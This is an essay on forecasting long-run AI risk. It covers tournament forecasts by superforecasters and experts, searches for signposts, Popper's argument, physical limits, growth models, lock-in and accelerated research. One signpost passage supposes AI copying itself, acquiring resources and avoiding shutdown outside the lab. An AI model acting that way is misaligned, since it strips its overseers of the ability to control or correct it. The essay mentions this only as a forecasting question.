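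Rose Hadshar, who summarised the results with the institute, gives these median forecasts for AI. Catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in population to below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
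| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of extinction risk was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about eight times for 2100, though the gap in percentage points was wider for later dates. The AI experts' estimates come from about 30 people, since most of the 80 experts worked on other subjects.

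The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) notes that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This pattern looks more like a general difference in how fragile people think the world is than a result of what they know about AI.

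Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so a sixfold gap remained. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered the survey.) Many of the arguments were about questions outside computer science, such as whether anything could kill people in very remote places and whether governments would hand AI control of critical systems.

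Both groups also gave inconsistent answers about AI's effect on growth. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports forecasts for "transformative AI", which the survey defined as any scenario in which the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year. The AI experts' median forecast was a 15% chance of this by 2070, but only 5% when the same survey asked about growth above 15% at any time before 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 also happens by 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, giving 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100, so forecasting skill seems to have reduced the inconsistency without eliminating it.

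Few participants changed their minds, despite four months of discussion and prizes for persuasion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is easier to explain if participants looked for support for their existing views, knowing that nobody could soon prove them wrong, than if they weighed the evidence impartially. As evidence, it reports that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

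However, the tournament was a fairly weak test of persuasion. Participants had to spread their attention over many questions. One, Peter McCluskey, would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Another recalled that feedback from others often took more than a week to arrive, and by then the original reasoning was hard to remember.

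### What the first 38 results showed

The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be scored by mid-2025, counting each date separately. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

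On AI, both groups expected too little. The table shows the probability that each gave to the progress that actually occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
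| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, superforecasters would have an average Brier score of 0.82 and experts 0.58. Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The experts were clearly less wrong, but their record hardly justifies ignoring everyone else.

The experts may also have done better on AI partly because they expected more change in general, which would have helped them even without special insight into AI. The same habit could explain why they did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted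 320,000 and experts 600,000.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Still, before deferring to a specialist on such questions, it is worth checking whether the specialist predicts better than a simple extension of the trend.

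Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress in AI than experts do. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than the experts did. In the 25-year study of world politics, specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders.

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100 and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-run risk than the rest, so neither camp can cite its short-range record as proof that it is right about extinction.

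This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range forecasting. To test that, researchers would have to compare short-range accuracy with long-range accuracy, and nobody will know the long-range results for decades. The test was also weak, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of an individual's skill, which tends to hide any real correlation. Most of the questions were unrelated to AI, so someone could be excellent at predicting AI benchmarks and still have an average overall score because of mistakes on other topics, such as hydrogen.

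The next large set of forecasts can be checked in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and AI experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. Only five AI experts answered that question, so even a clear result will be weak evidence about experts as a group.

### A search for signposts

Some readers suspected that the tournament's two sides had never properly understood each other, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers chose 11 people who were sceptical of extinction by AI and 11 who were concerned about it (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers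 who knew a lot about AI.

Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The two groups still disagreed about as much as before on how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI rather than to anything the sceptics had told them.

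The main task was to find good signposts, meaning near-term observations that both sides agree in advance would count for or against a long-run claim. Participants and organisers proposed about 250. Participants then estimated how likely the most promising events were to happen by 2030, and how likely a catastrophe would be if each one did. A useful signpost has to be reasonably likely to change people's minds, so a very alarming event that almost nobody expects makes a poor one.

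The best signpost concerned METR, the group that measures AI's time horizons. It asked whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with one sceptic and one concerned participant, whose estimates of catastrophe were 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the answer is yes, the concerned participant would go up to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely move, so the gap would widen to 30.3 points. If the answer is no, it would narrow to 19.2. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives a 22% chance of yes, so the gap they should expect afterwards is:

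$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6$$

The best signpost would therefore remove only about one percentage point of disagreement, or roughly 5%.

Part of the reason is that people whose estimates are consistent can't expect evidence to move them very far from a probability near zero. A sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any event that would raise the estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The concerned group had more room to move, but the events that would have reassured them most seemed unlikely to them. A widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, would have cut their median to 2%, but they gave it a 5% chance of arriving by 2030.

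Several popular topics had little value as signposts. Faster US economic growth would have changed neither group's median estimate. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, the sceptics' median would have risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's would have fallen from about 24% to 20%. AI solved several famous open problems in 2026. Judging by the participants' own estimates, this should have done little to settle their disagreement, whether or not the solutions meet the question's exact terms.

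Each side also paid most attention to its own kind of expert. The concerned participants said their median risk estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates. The sceptics' median would stay at 0.1%. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. This may be sensible, since people usually know which colleagues reason carefully, but the two groups could then see the same events and disagree even more.

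These results come from a small group and a limited list of questions. Participants considered each signpost separately, so several alarming results together might have changed their views much more. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) continued the search by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced another 75 questions.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

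The two sides were closer on some very long-range questions. The sceptics' median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100, and the concerned group's was 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of a set of bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance.

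This is partly because the list includes outcomes much less severe than extinction, which the sceptics had always found more plausible. Timing also matters. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. If the sceptics' 30% risk were spread evenly over the thousand years, only about 2 of those 30 percentage points would fall before 2100. One sceptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

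The two groups' agreement shows that "sceptic" is a misleading word for people who think AI has a 30% chance of doing enormous harm, but it is not evidence that either group can forecast a thousand years ahead.

The remaining dispute was largely about which past cases to learn from. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans drove many large mammals to extinction, and that humans might fare as badly against something more intelligent. The concerned group was also more willing than the sceptics to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Nobody could determine which past cases to use just from knowing how a present-day model works.

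### Selection and incentives

Critics allege that members of both groups had reasons to lean one way. The experts in the 2022 tournament were an unusual sample. The organisers posted an advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who worry about existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been the most interested in existential risk. McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning" among the people he met, according to his account in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023).

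The adversarial collaboration deliberately recruited people for their views, which made the selection problem worse. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. That was a good way to find strong advocates, but the concerned group's 20% estimate can't be taken as typical of AI researchers.

Careers can also affect what people believe, or at least what they say. A safety researcher's funding depends partly on other people taking the danger seriously. Employees of AI companies have reasons to exaggerate what their products will do and to play down the need for regulation. Superforecasters owe their reputations to tournaments in which dramatic events rarely happen, so they may give low probabilities out of habit.

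Ordinary accuracy scores would do little to correct either bias on extinction. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, a 3% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.0009 and a 0.38% forecast will have one of about 0.00001. If it has, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that such tiny rewards influenced anyone and puts more weight on a real difference of opinion. He seems right about the scores, but friends and employers may still have had an influence.

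One way to test these allegations is to check forecasts that have come due. If AI experts were simply promoting their field, they should have predicted too much progress, but in 2022 they predicted too little. The suspicion that superforecasters lean towards "nothing will happen" fits their AI forecasts better, but not their forecasts about hydrogen and carbon capture, where they expected too much progress. It is harder to tell why worried participants made extreme forecasts only for distant dates. They may exaggerate when no one can check, or they may sincerely expect the danger to arrive after 2030.

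Anyone who needs a short-range forecast can pool forecasts from both groups rather than choose between them. In the tournament, the median of many people's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a much larger gain than from choosing superforecasters over experts or the reverse. Pooling works because some people's errors cancel out others', so it works less well when everyone errs in the same direction, as both groups did about AI in 2022.

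## What can be known about the next few centuries

Finding better forecasters would help little with the year 2200 if nobody can know anything useful about it. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that nobody can. He claimed to prove it by logic, so no track record, good or bad, would settle whether he was right.

### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking historicism, the belief that social scientists can find laws or trends in history and use them to predict where a society is heading. He had Marxism in mind, among other doctrines. Vaden Masrani revived the argument in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an attack on the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority. As Popper set it out in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the main steps are:

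1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism fails.

Few people would deny Popper's premise that new knowledge influences history, since inventions such as the atomic bomb and the contraceptive pill changed how countries fight and how families live. He called the premise that we cannot predict future knowledge the decisive step, and defended it by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with the wheel. Someone in the Stone Age who predicted its invention would have to explain what a wheel is, and would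 then have invented it.

Popper also gave a more technical version of the argument, and he credited its method of proof to Alan Turing, who had suggested it to him in about 1950. If a scientist, a computer or a whole society of them tries to work out today what it will discover next year, it has to go through the reasoning that leads to the discovery, so the prediction comes no earlier than the discovery itself. A fast researcher might predict a slower one's results, but a society has nobody outside it to predict its discoveries.

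David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, applies the argument to energy. In Joe Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, he says that a forecaster in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because nobody knew that radioactivity could be a source of energy. Even a forecaster who knew about nuclear power might have expected it to replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century and prevent global warming, without foreseeing the environmental movement that would turn people against it. Deutsch counts moral and political ideas as knowledge too, and thinks they are just as hard to foresee.

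Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which seeks answers that existing knowledge cannot supply. Times Higher Education's review of Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* retells an example from the 1970s. A friend argued that colour television would divide society, because the screens needed a rare element, europium, to produce red, and only some people could afford it. The friend had not imagined liquid-crystal screens. Deutsch also holds that probabilities do not apply to questions like this, according to *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a summary of one of his talks.

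Even so, Deutsch admires one forecast about history. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in the title of a 1970 book whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and explained why it could not last much longer. Deutsch says Amalrik was only five years out, though the country survived until 1991. Amalrik was right about how weak the Soviet system was, but he expected a war with China to bring on the collapse, and that war never came.

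### What the argument leaves open

Popper's argument applies to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them, and he accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. Anders Sandberg, who studies very long-range futures, discussed which kinds of prediction are possible and where Popper's critique "overshoots its goal" in *Popper vs macrohistory* (2021), a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society.

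The argument that future knowledge can't be predicted goes too far if it rules out knowing that a discovery is possible, or likely, without knowing its content. An article in Mises Wire objects that people may foresee future knowledge in outline even if they can't know the details. For example, the experts who gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 did not need to know how the proof would go.

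Engineers can sometimes show that a machine would work before it is built. Sandberg calls this exploratory engineering and gives an example in Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023). In the late 1930s, members of the British Interplanetary Society worked out what it would take to send a person to the Moon and back with solid-fuel rockets. After the war, they revised the design using what they had learned from the German V-2. The Apollo rockets looked quite different, but the society was right that the trip was possible. Its members could not have known that the United States would pay for it, or when.

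Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that AI and climate forecasts differ in degree but not in kind. Masrani argues that this comparison doesn't justify long-run AI forecasts, because climate forecasts use physical laws that hold everywhere and always, such as those behind the greenhouse effect, while AI forecasts use trends that eventually stop, such as cheaper computing.

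The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't separate climate from AI. The temperature in 2100 depends on emissions, which depend on inventions and political decisions that nobody can foresee, so climatologists make separate forecasts for several emissions paths. AI forecasters can also state conditions, so the claims to look for are those whose conditions are few, explicit and likely to hold.

### Physical limits

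Claims about physical limits are the long-run claims least exposed to Popper's argument, because a physical limit applies to every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. Europium, by contrast, was essential to one design of television.

Sandberg's favourite is the Landauer limit, which he explains in Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024). A computer erases a bit when it sets a memory cell to 1 regardless of what the cell held before. This destroys the record of the old value, and by the second law of thermodynamics the computer has to give off at least a certain amount of heat in exchange:

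$$E = kT \ln 2$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the minimum is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit. A data centre that uses a gigawatt at that temperature can therefore erase at most about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ bits a second, whatever hardware it uses.

The physicist Charles Bennett showed that computing does not in principle require erasing information, so the energy available does not by itself limit how much computing can be done. An ordinary AND gate gives 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so nobody can work out the inputs from a 0. A reversible gate keeps extra bits that allow the inputs to be recovered. A computer built from such gates can produce an answer, copy it out and then run in reverse to clear its memory. Sandberg adds that these machines would have to be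 very cold or rather slow, so practical limits remain, but they are much harder to calculate.

A limit can also fail because the physics is incomplete. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun could not keep people warm for many millions of years more, unless there were "sources now unknown to us". Nuclear fusion was such a source, and it will keep the Sun shining for about another five billion years.

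Most physical limits are too distant to matter in the next few centuries, except where something grows exponentially. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. As the physicist Tom Murphy pointed out in 2011, energy use that grows by 2.3% a year, close to its average pace since 1900, would equal all that sunlight in about 400 years. We can therefore predict, without foreseeing any invention, that growth in energy use on Earth will have to slow well before then.

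Even so, people could keep getting richer. Sandberg describes a graph in which energy use per person stopped rising in the early 1970s while incomes kept growing.

Physical limits are also not enough to predict what people will choose to do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg discussed two futures that known physics seems to allow. In one, people and their descendants settle other galaxies. In the other, they copy their minds into computers that run on solar panels in part of the Sahara and have little effect on the outside world. Sandberg says the difficulty is that nobody knows what future people will want.

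### Extrapolated growth

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three modes of growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, while the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years. Each new mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another mode began and the pattern held, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought the data weakly suggested that such a mode might appear within a century.

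The pattern is weak evidence because it consists of only two transitions. The industrial figure is also the pace that the fitted curve eventually approaches, and the world economy has never sustained it. Even in the fast-growing decades after the Second World War, output took about 14 years to double.

David Roodman fitted one continuous curve instead, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. In the simplest form of the model, the growth rate $g$ depends on the size of the economy, $Y$:

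$$g = aY^B$$

Growth is steady if $B$ is zero, but if $B$ is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, because more people with more resources have more ideas, which support more people. Output then becomes infinite after $1/(Bg_0)$ years, where $g_0$ is the growth rate today. With $B$ at 0.5, which is close to Roodman's estimate, and growth at 3% a year, this takes 67 years. Roodman's full model includes random shocks, and its median date for infinite output was 2047.

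Roodman took the result as a sign that the steady growth of the past century may be less stable than it looks, and that the economy could accelerate sharply or collapse. He did not think that output would become infinite. Recent growth also fits the curve badly. In the simple version, for output to become infinite in 2047, it would have had to grow about 7% in 2020, more than twice its recent rate.

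Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot made a similar prediction in a 1960 article in *Science*. They fitted a curve of this kind to the world's population, which by their equation would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population that day was about 8.3 billion. The curve had fitted many centuries of estimates, and it stayed accurate for another decade or so after the article. Then birth rates fell, because people who became richer no longer had more children.

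In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that estimates of population and output before about 1500 are too uncertain to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or stayed very slow until a single jump at the Industrial Revolution. A single jump would be a poor reason to expect another one.

Defenders of these models can reply that AI would restore the broken link, since a rich society could build more AI researchers even if it had fewer children. That is possible, but the argument then depends on a claim about AI, and the two million years of data add little support. Sceptics who expect 3% growth for the next three centuries are also extrapolating.

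### Competition and standard economics

*An Apologia for Theoretical History* answers Popper by suggesting that historians look for stable sets of local or middle-range laws, instead of one universal law of history. Supply and demand is a good candidate. Prices respond to scarcity in very different societies, so economists may be able to say something about a society that does not exist yet.

Hanson tried this in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He supposed that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it as software before anyone builds another kind of human-level AI. He called such an emulation an "em". Assuming fairly light regulation, he used standard economics, physics and other fields to work out what a world full of ems would be like.

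The reasoning about wages shows how the method works. Suppose the hardware for an em costs $1,000 a year and the em can earn $50,000. Anyone who owns hardware can profit by making another copy, and will keep doing so until the extra workers push wages down to about $1,000. An economist can reach this conclusion without knowing what jobs the ems do or how the hardware works. Hanson also concluded that most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand people, and that the economy would double every month or so.

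The book's starting point now looks unlikely. Sandberg said in 2023 that researchers had mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain and had enough computing power to run it, but could not yet work out the neurons' properties from images. Language models have also taken over much of the work that Hanson expected ems to do first.

The claim about wages applies to any worker that is cheap to copy, whether or not it was made from a brain scan. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse report a price trend that fits this claim. Running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later it cost about $0.04. Much of the fall came from better hardware and software, but competition led providers to pass the savings on to customers.

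The claim depends on governments allowing people to make copies and on no company controlling the supply. Politics can easily interfere with either condition. Sandberg notes that governments regulated nuclear reactors tightly because reactors are also useful for making weapons. This helped tie the industry to large, expensive plants, while solar panels became steadily cheaper. An economist who assumed free competition between energy sources would not have predicted this outcome.

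A much older forecast, made by John Maynard Keynes in 1930, gives some idea of how long economic reasoning can hold up. He predicted that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. With four years to go, they are roughly five times higher in Britain and the United States. Tarsney says in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* that accurate and non-trivial predictions more than a century ahead are very hard to find, and Keynes's comes close. But Keynes misjudged what people would want. He expected them to use the gains for leisure and work about fifteen hours a week, and full-time employees still work more than twice that.

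### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when some feature of a civilisation, such as its values or its rulers, becomes very hard to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could make it technically possible to preserve an institution and its goals for millions of years.

Today's institutions change partly because leaders die, their successors want different things and officials disobey. AGI would not have to age, and an institution could staff itself with copies that all share its founders' goals. It could also protect those goals from errors. Suppose it stores nine copies of them, each with a 1% chance of damage in any year, and repairs them annually by majority vote. The vote goes wrong only if at least five copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of about:

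$$\binom{9}{5}(0.01)^5 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-8}$$

This is roughly one chance in 80 million a year. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a flaw in their shared design or a successful coup could damage all nine at once. The institution would also need AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

Preserving the words of a goal may not preserve its meaning. The US Supreme Court allowed racial segregation under the Fourteenth Amendment in 1896 and ruled it unconstitutional in public schools in 1954, although the amendment's wording had not changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing whole minds as well as documents, so that an institution can ask what its founders would have thought about a new case. This would help if the founders had a clear opinion, but if two stored founders disagreed about a situation neither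 had imagined, the institution would still have to choose between their views.

Deutsch says that almost all past civilisations were static until nature or other people destroyed them, and that a little more knowledge would have saved them. A locked-in regime that suppresses research might be destroyed in the same way, while one that permits it might face ideas and weapons that its founders never planned for. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can answer that AGI could continue doing science without changing its goals. It is less clear whether AGI could also keep everyone else from using the results, so a lasting lock-in probably requires a ruler with no serious rivals.

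Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century may be the most important in history, lists lock-in as a weak point of that argument. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

If lock-in happened, forecasting would become much easier afterwards. Suppose one of four countries, each equally likely, will gain permanent control of the world in the 2060s. A forecaster in 2026 can say that whoever rules in 2200 will probably still rule in 2300, but can give each country only a 25% chance of being that ruler. By 2070 everyone knows which country succeeded. If it has a 0.01% chance of losing control in any year, an observer can then be about 98% confident that it will still rule in 2300.

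Deutsch makes the same point about static societies. Someone living halfway through a 400-year empire could correctly predict that their great-great-grandchildren would suffer from the same diseases, but could not know that the empire was halfway through its life. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that a civilisation's risk of collapse doesn't seem to rise with its age, so old age wouldn't indicate that the end was near.

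Definitions can make lock-in seem more certain than it is. *What is lock in* collects several definitions, including one under which a feature is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. Any feature that meets this definition is predictable, but that is no reason to think any feature will meet it.

### A century of change in ten years

"The next few centuries" can also mean an amount of technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century's worth of progress within a decade. If so, people alive today would face changes they might otherwise have expected in 2126.

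MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument concerns the total amount of research done by people and AI. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI models of a given ability become about ten times cheaper to run each year, and that the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year. When AI does as much research as people do, the total is twice the human amount, and a year later it is about 26 times the human amount.

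If only the amount of research mattered, AI would need less than three years from that day to do as much research as people would otherwise do in a century of 4% growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that it would take less than ten years. Their growth rates are trends that may stop, but according to a summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the conclusion holds even if computing power stops growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement.

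"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates faster progress by describing the hundred years after 1925 squeezed into ten. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb early in 1927. Astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People would not think any faster, so they would have to follow events as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

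The number of years a forecast covers would then be a poor guide to how much change it must allow for. A forecast for 2040 might have to allow for as many new inventions as a forecast for 2126 normally would, and by Popper's reasoning it would be correspondingly harder to make. This is a problem for the near-term view, because five years could contain fifty years of ordinary technological change. But elections would be no more frequent and children would grow up no faster, so a five-year forecast could be very long-range for laboratory equipment while remaining short-range for the membership of parliament.

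The main objection is that research involves more than thinking. If AI can't speed up a share $a$ of the time it takes, and makes the rest $k$ times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of:

$$S = \frac{1}{a + (1-a)/k}$$

If waiting for experiments takes up 20% of research time, research can never become more than five times faster, however large $k$ is, so a century of progress would take at least twenty years. A tenfold increase requires that share to be below 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than particle physics or drug development. AI could reduce the delay by running experiments in parallel or replacing some with simulations, but it could not establish within a year whether a drug is safe to take for ten years.

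The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows both sides of this. AI sped up the mathematics, but not the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait.

Discoveries may also become harder to make. Sandberg points out that the cost of intelligence and the difficulty of technology are independent, so progress might slow even if AI is cheap and plentiful. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But that increase took over forty years, and AI research effort growing 25-fold a year would offset it in less than one. The objection would succeed only if difficulty rose far faster than it did for chips, which could happen in fields that depend on ever larger machines.

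### Which claims survive best

The most reliable of these claims are about physical limits. New physics could overturn those limits, and people sometimes misread what they rule out, but no ordinary invention can break them. Economic claims come next, if they state their conditions. The forecast that wages will fall to the cost of hardware is poor on its own, but it would probably still be right in 2200 if it added the condition that anyone may copy workers freely.

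The compressed century is less certain than these because nobody knows how much of research AI will be unable to speed up, but people can check it fairly soon by seeing whether progress accelerates in fields that depend on slow experiments. Lock-in is even less certain because, although its defenders have a reasonable case that it is possible, nobody can test a design for a million-year institution in advance.

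Growth curves that predict specific dates are the least reliable forecasts. One predicted date has already passed without the predicted result, and actual growth is well behind Roodman's curve. These curves are still a useful warning against assuming that growth will stay at 3%.

The claims at the top of the list are also the least informative about politics. We can use them to forecast confidently that energy use on Earth will not keep growing at 2.3% a year for another five centuries, but they are of almost no use for predicting who will hold power in 2200.

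## Whether policy should use probabilities that cannot be checked

Unlike the physics behind a claim about energy use in 2500, an estimate that AI has a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 cannot be tested in time to be useful. On the near-term view, such estimates should not guide policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue the same about estimates of extinction risk from AI.

### The case against extinction estimates

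Forecasters usually defend a probability by pointing to past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for selling insurance. Comparable cases are harder to choose for one-off political events. In 2015, a forecaster could have compared a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. People have compared extinction by AI with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

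A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers estimate how often huge asteroids hit the Earth by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Calculations of how much computing power human-level AI needs rest on much weaker assumptions, and they don't cover whether people could control such a system.

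This leaves personal judgment, and the estimates in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of a hundred or more. People often trust someone with a good record without asking for reasons, but few would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year, because skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about forecasts of extinction by AI.

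### A trillion forecasts

Even a record of forecasting rare events might not help. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G states 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event.

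F is the better forecaster, but for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts under Brier scoring, or on the order of a hundred million under logarithmic scoring. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the logarithmic score as the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened.

So many forecasts are needed because F and G disagree on only one question in a hundred, and luck on ordinary questions hides the difference between them. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%, so F says 0.1% and G says 1%. If it doesn't happen, G's Brier score is worse by only 0.0001, since squaring a small error makes it tiny. On a question where both correctly say 70%, the score is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. That gap of 0.40, which is due to luck, is about 4,000 times the difference made by G's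 tenfold exaggeration. With logarithmic scoring the ratio is only about 90, so fewer forecasts are enough.

These figures are rough. An exact calculation for the logarithmic case gives about two billion forecasts instead of a hundred million. More importantly, the example assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both almost equally, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough.

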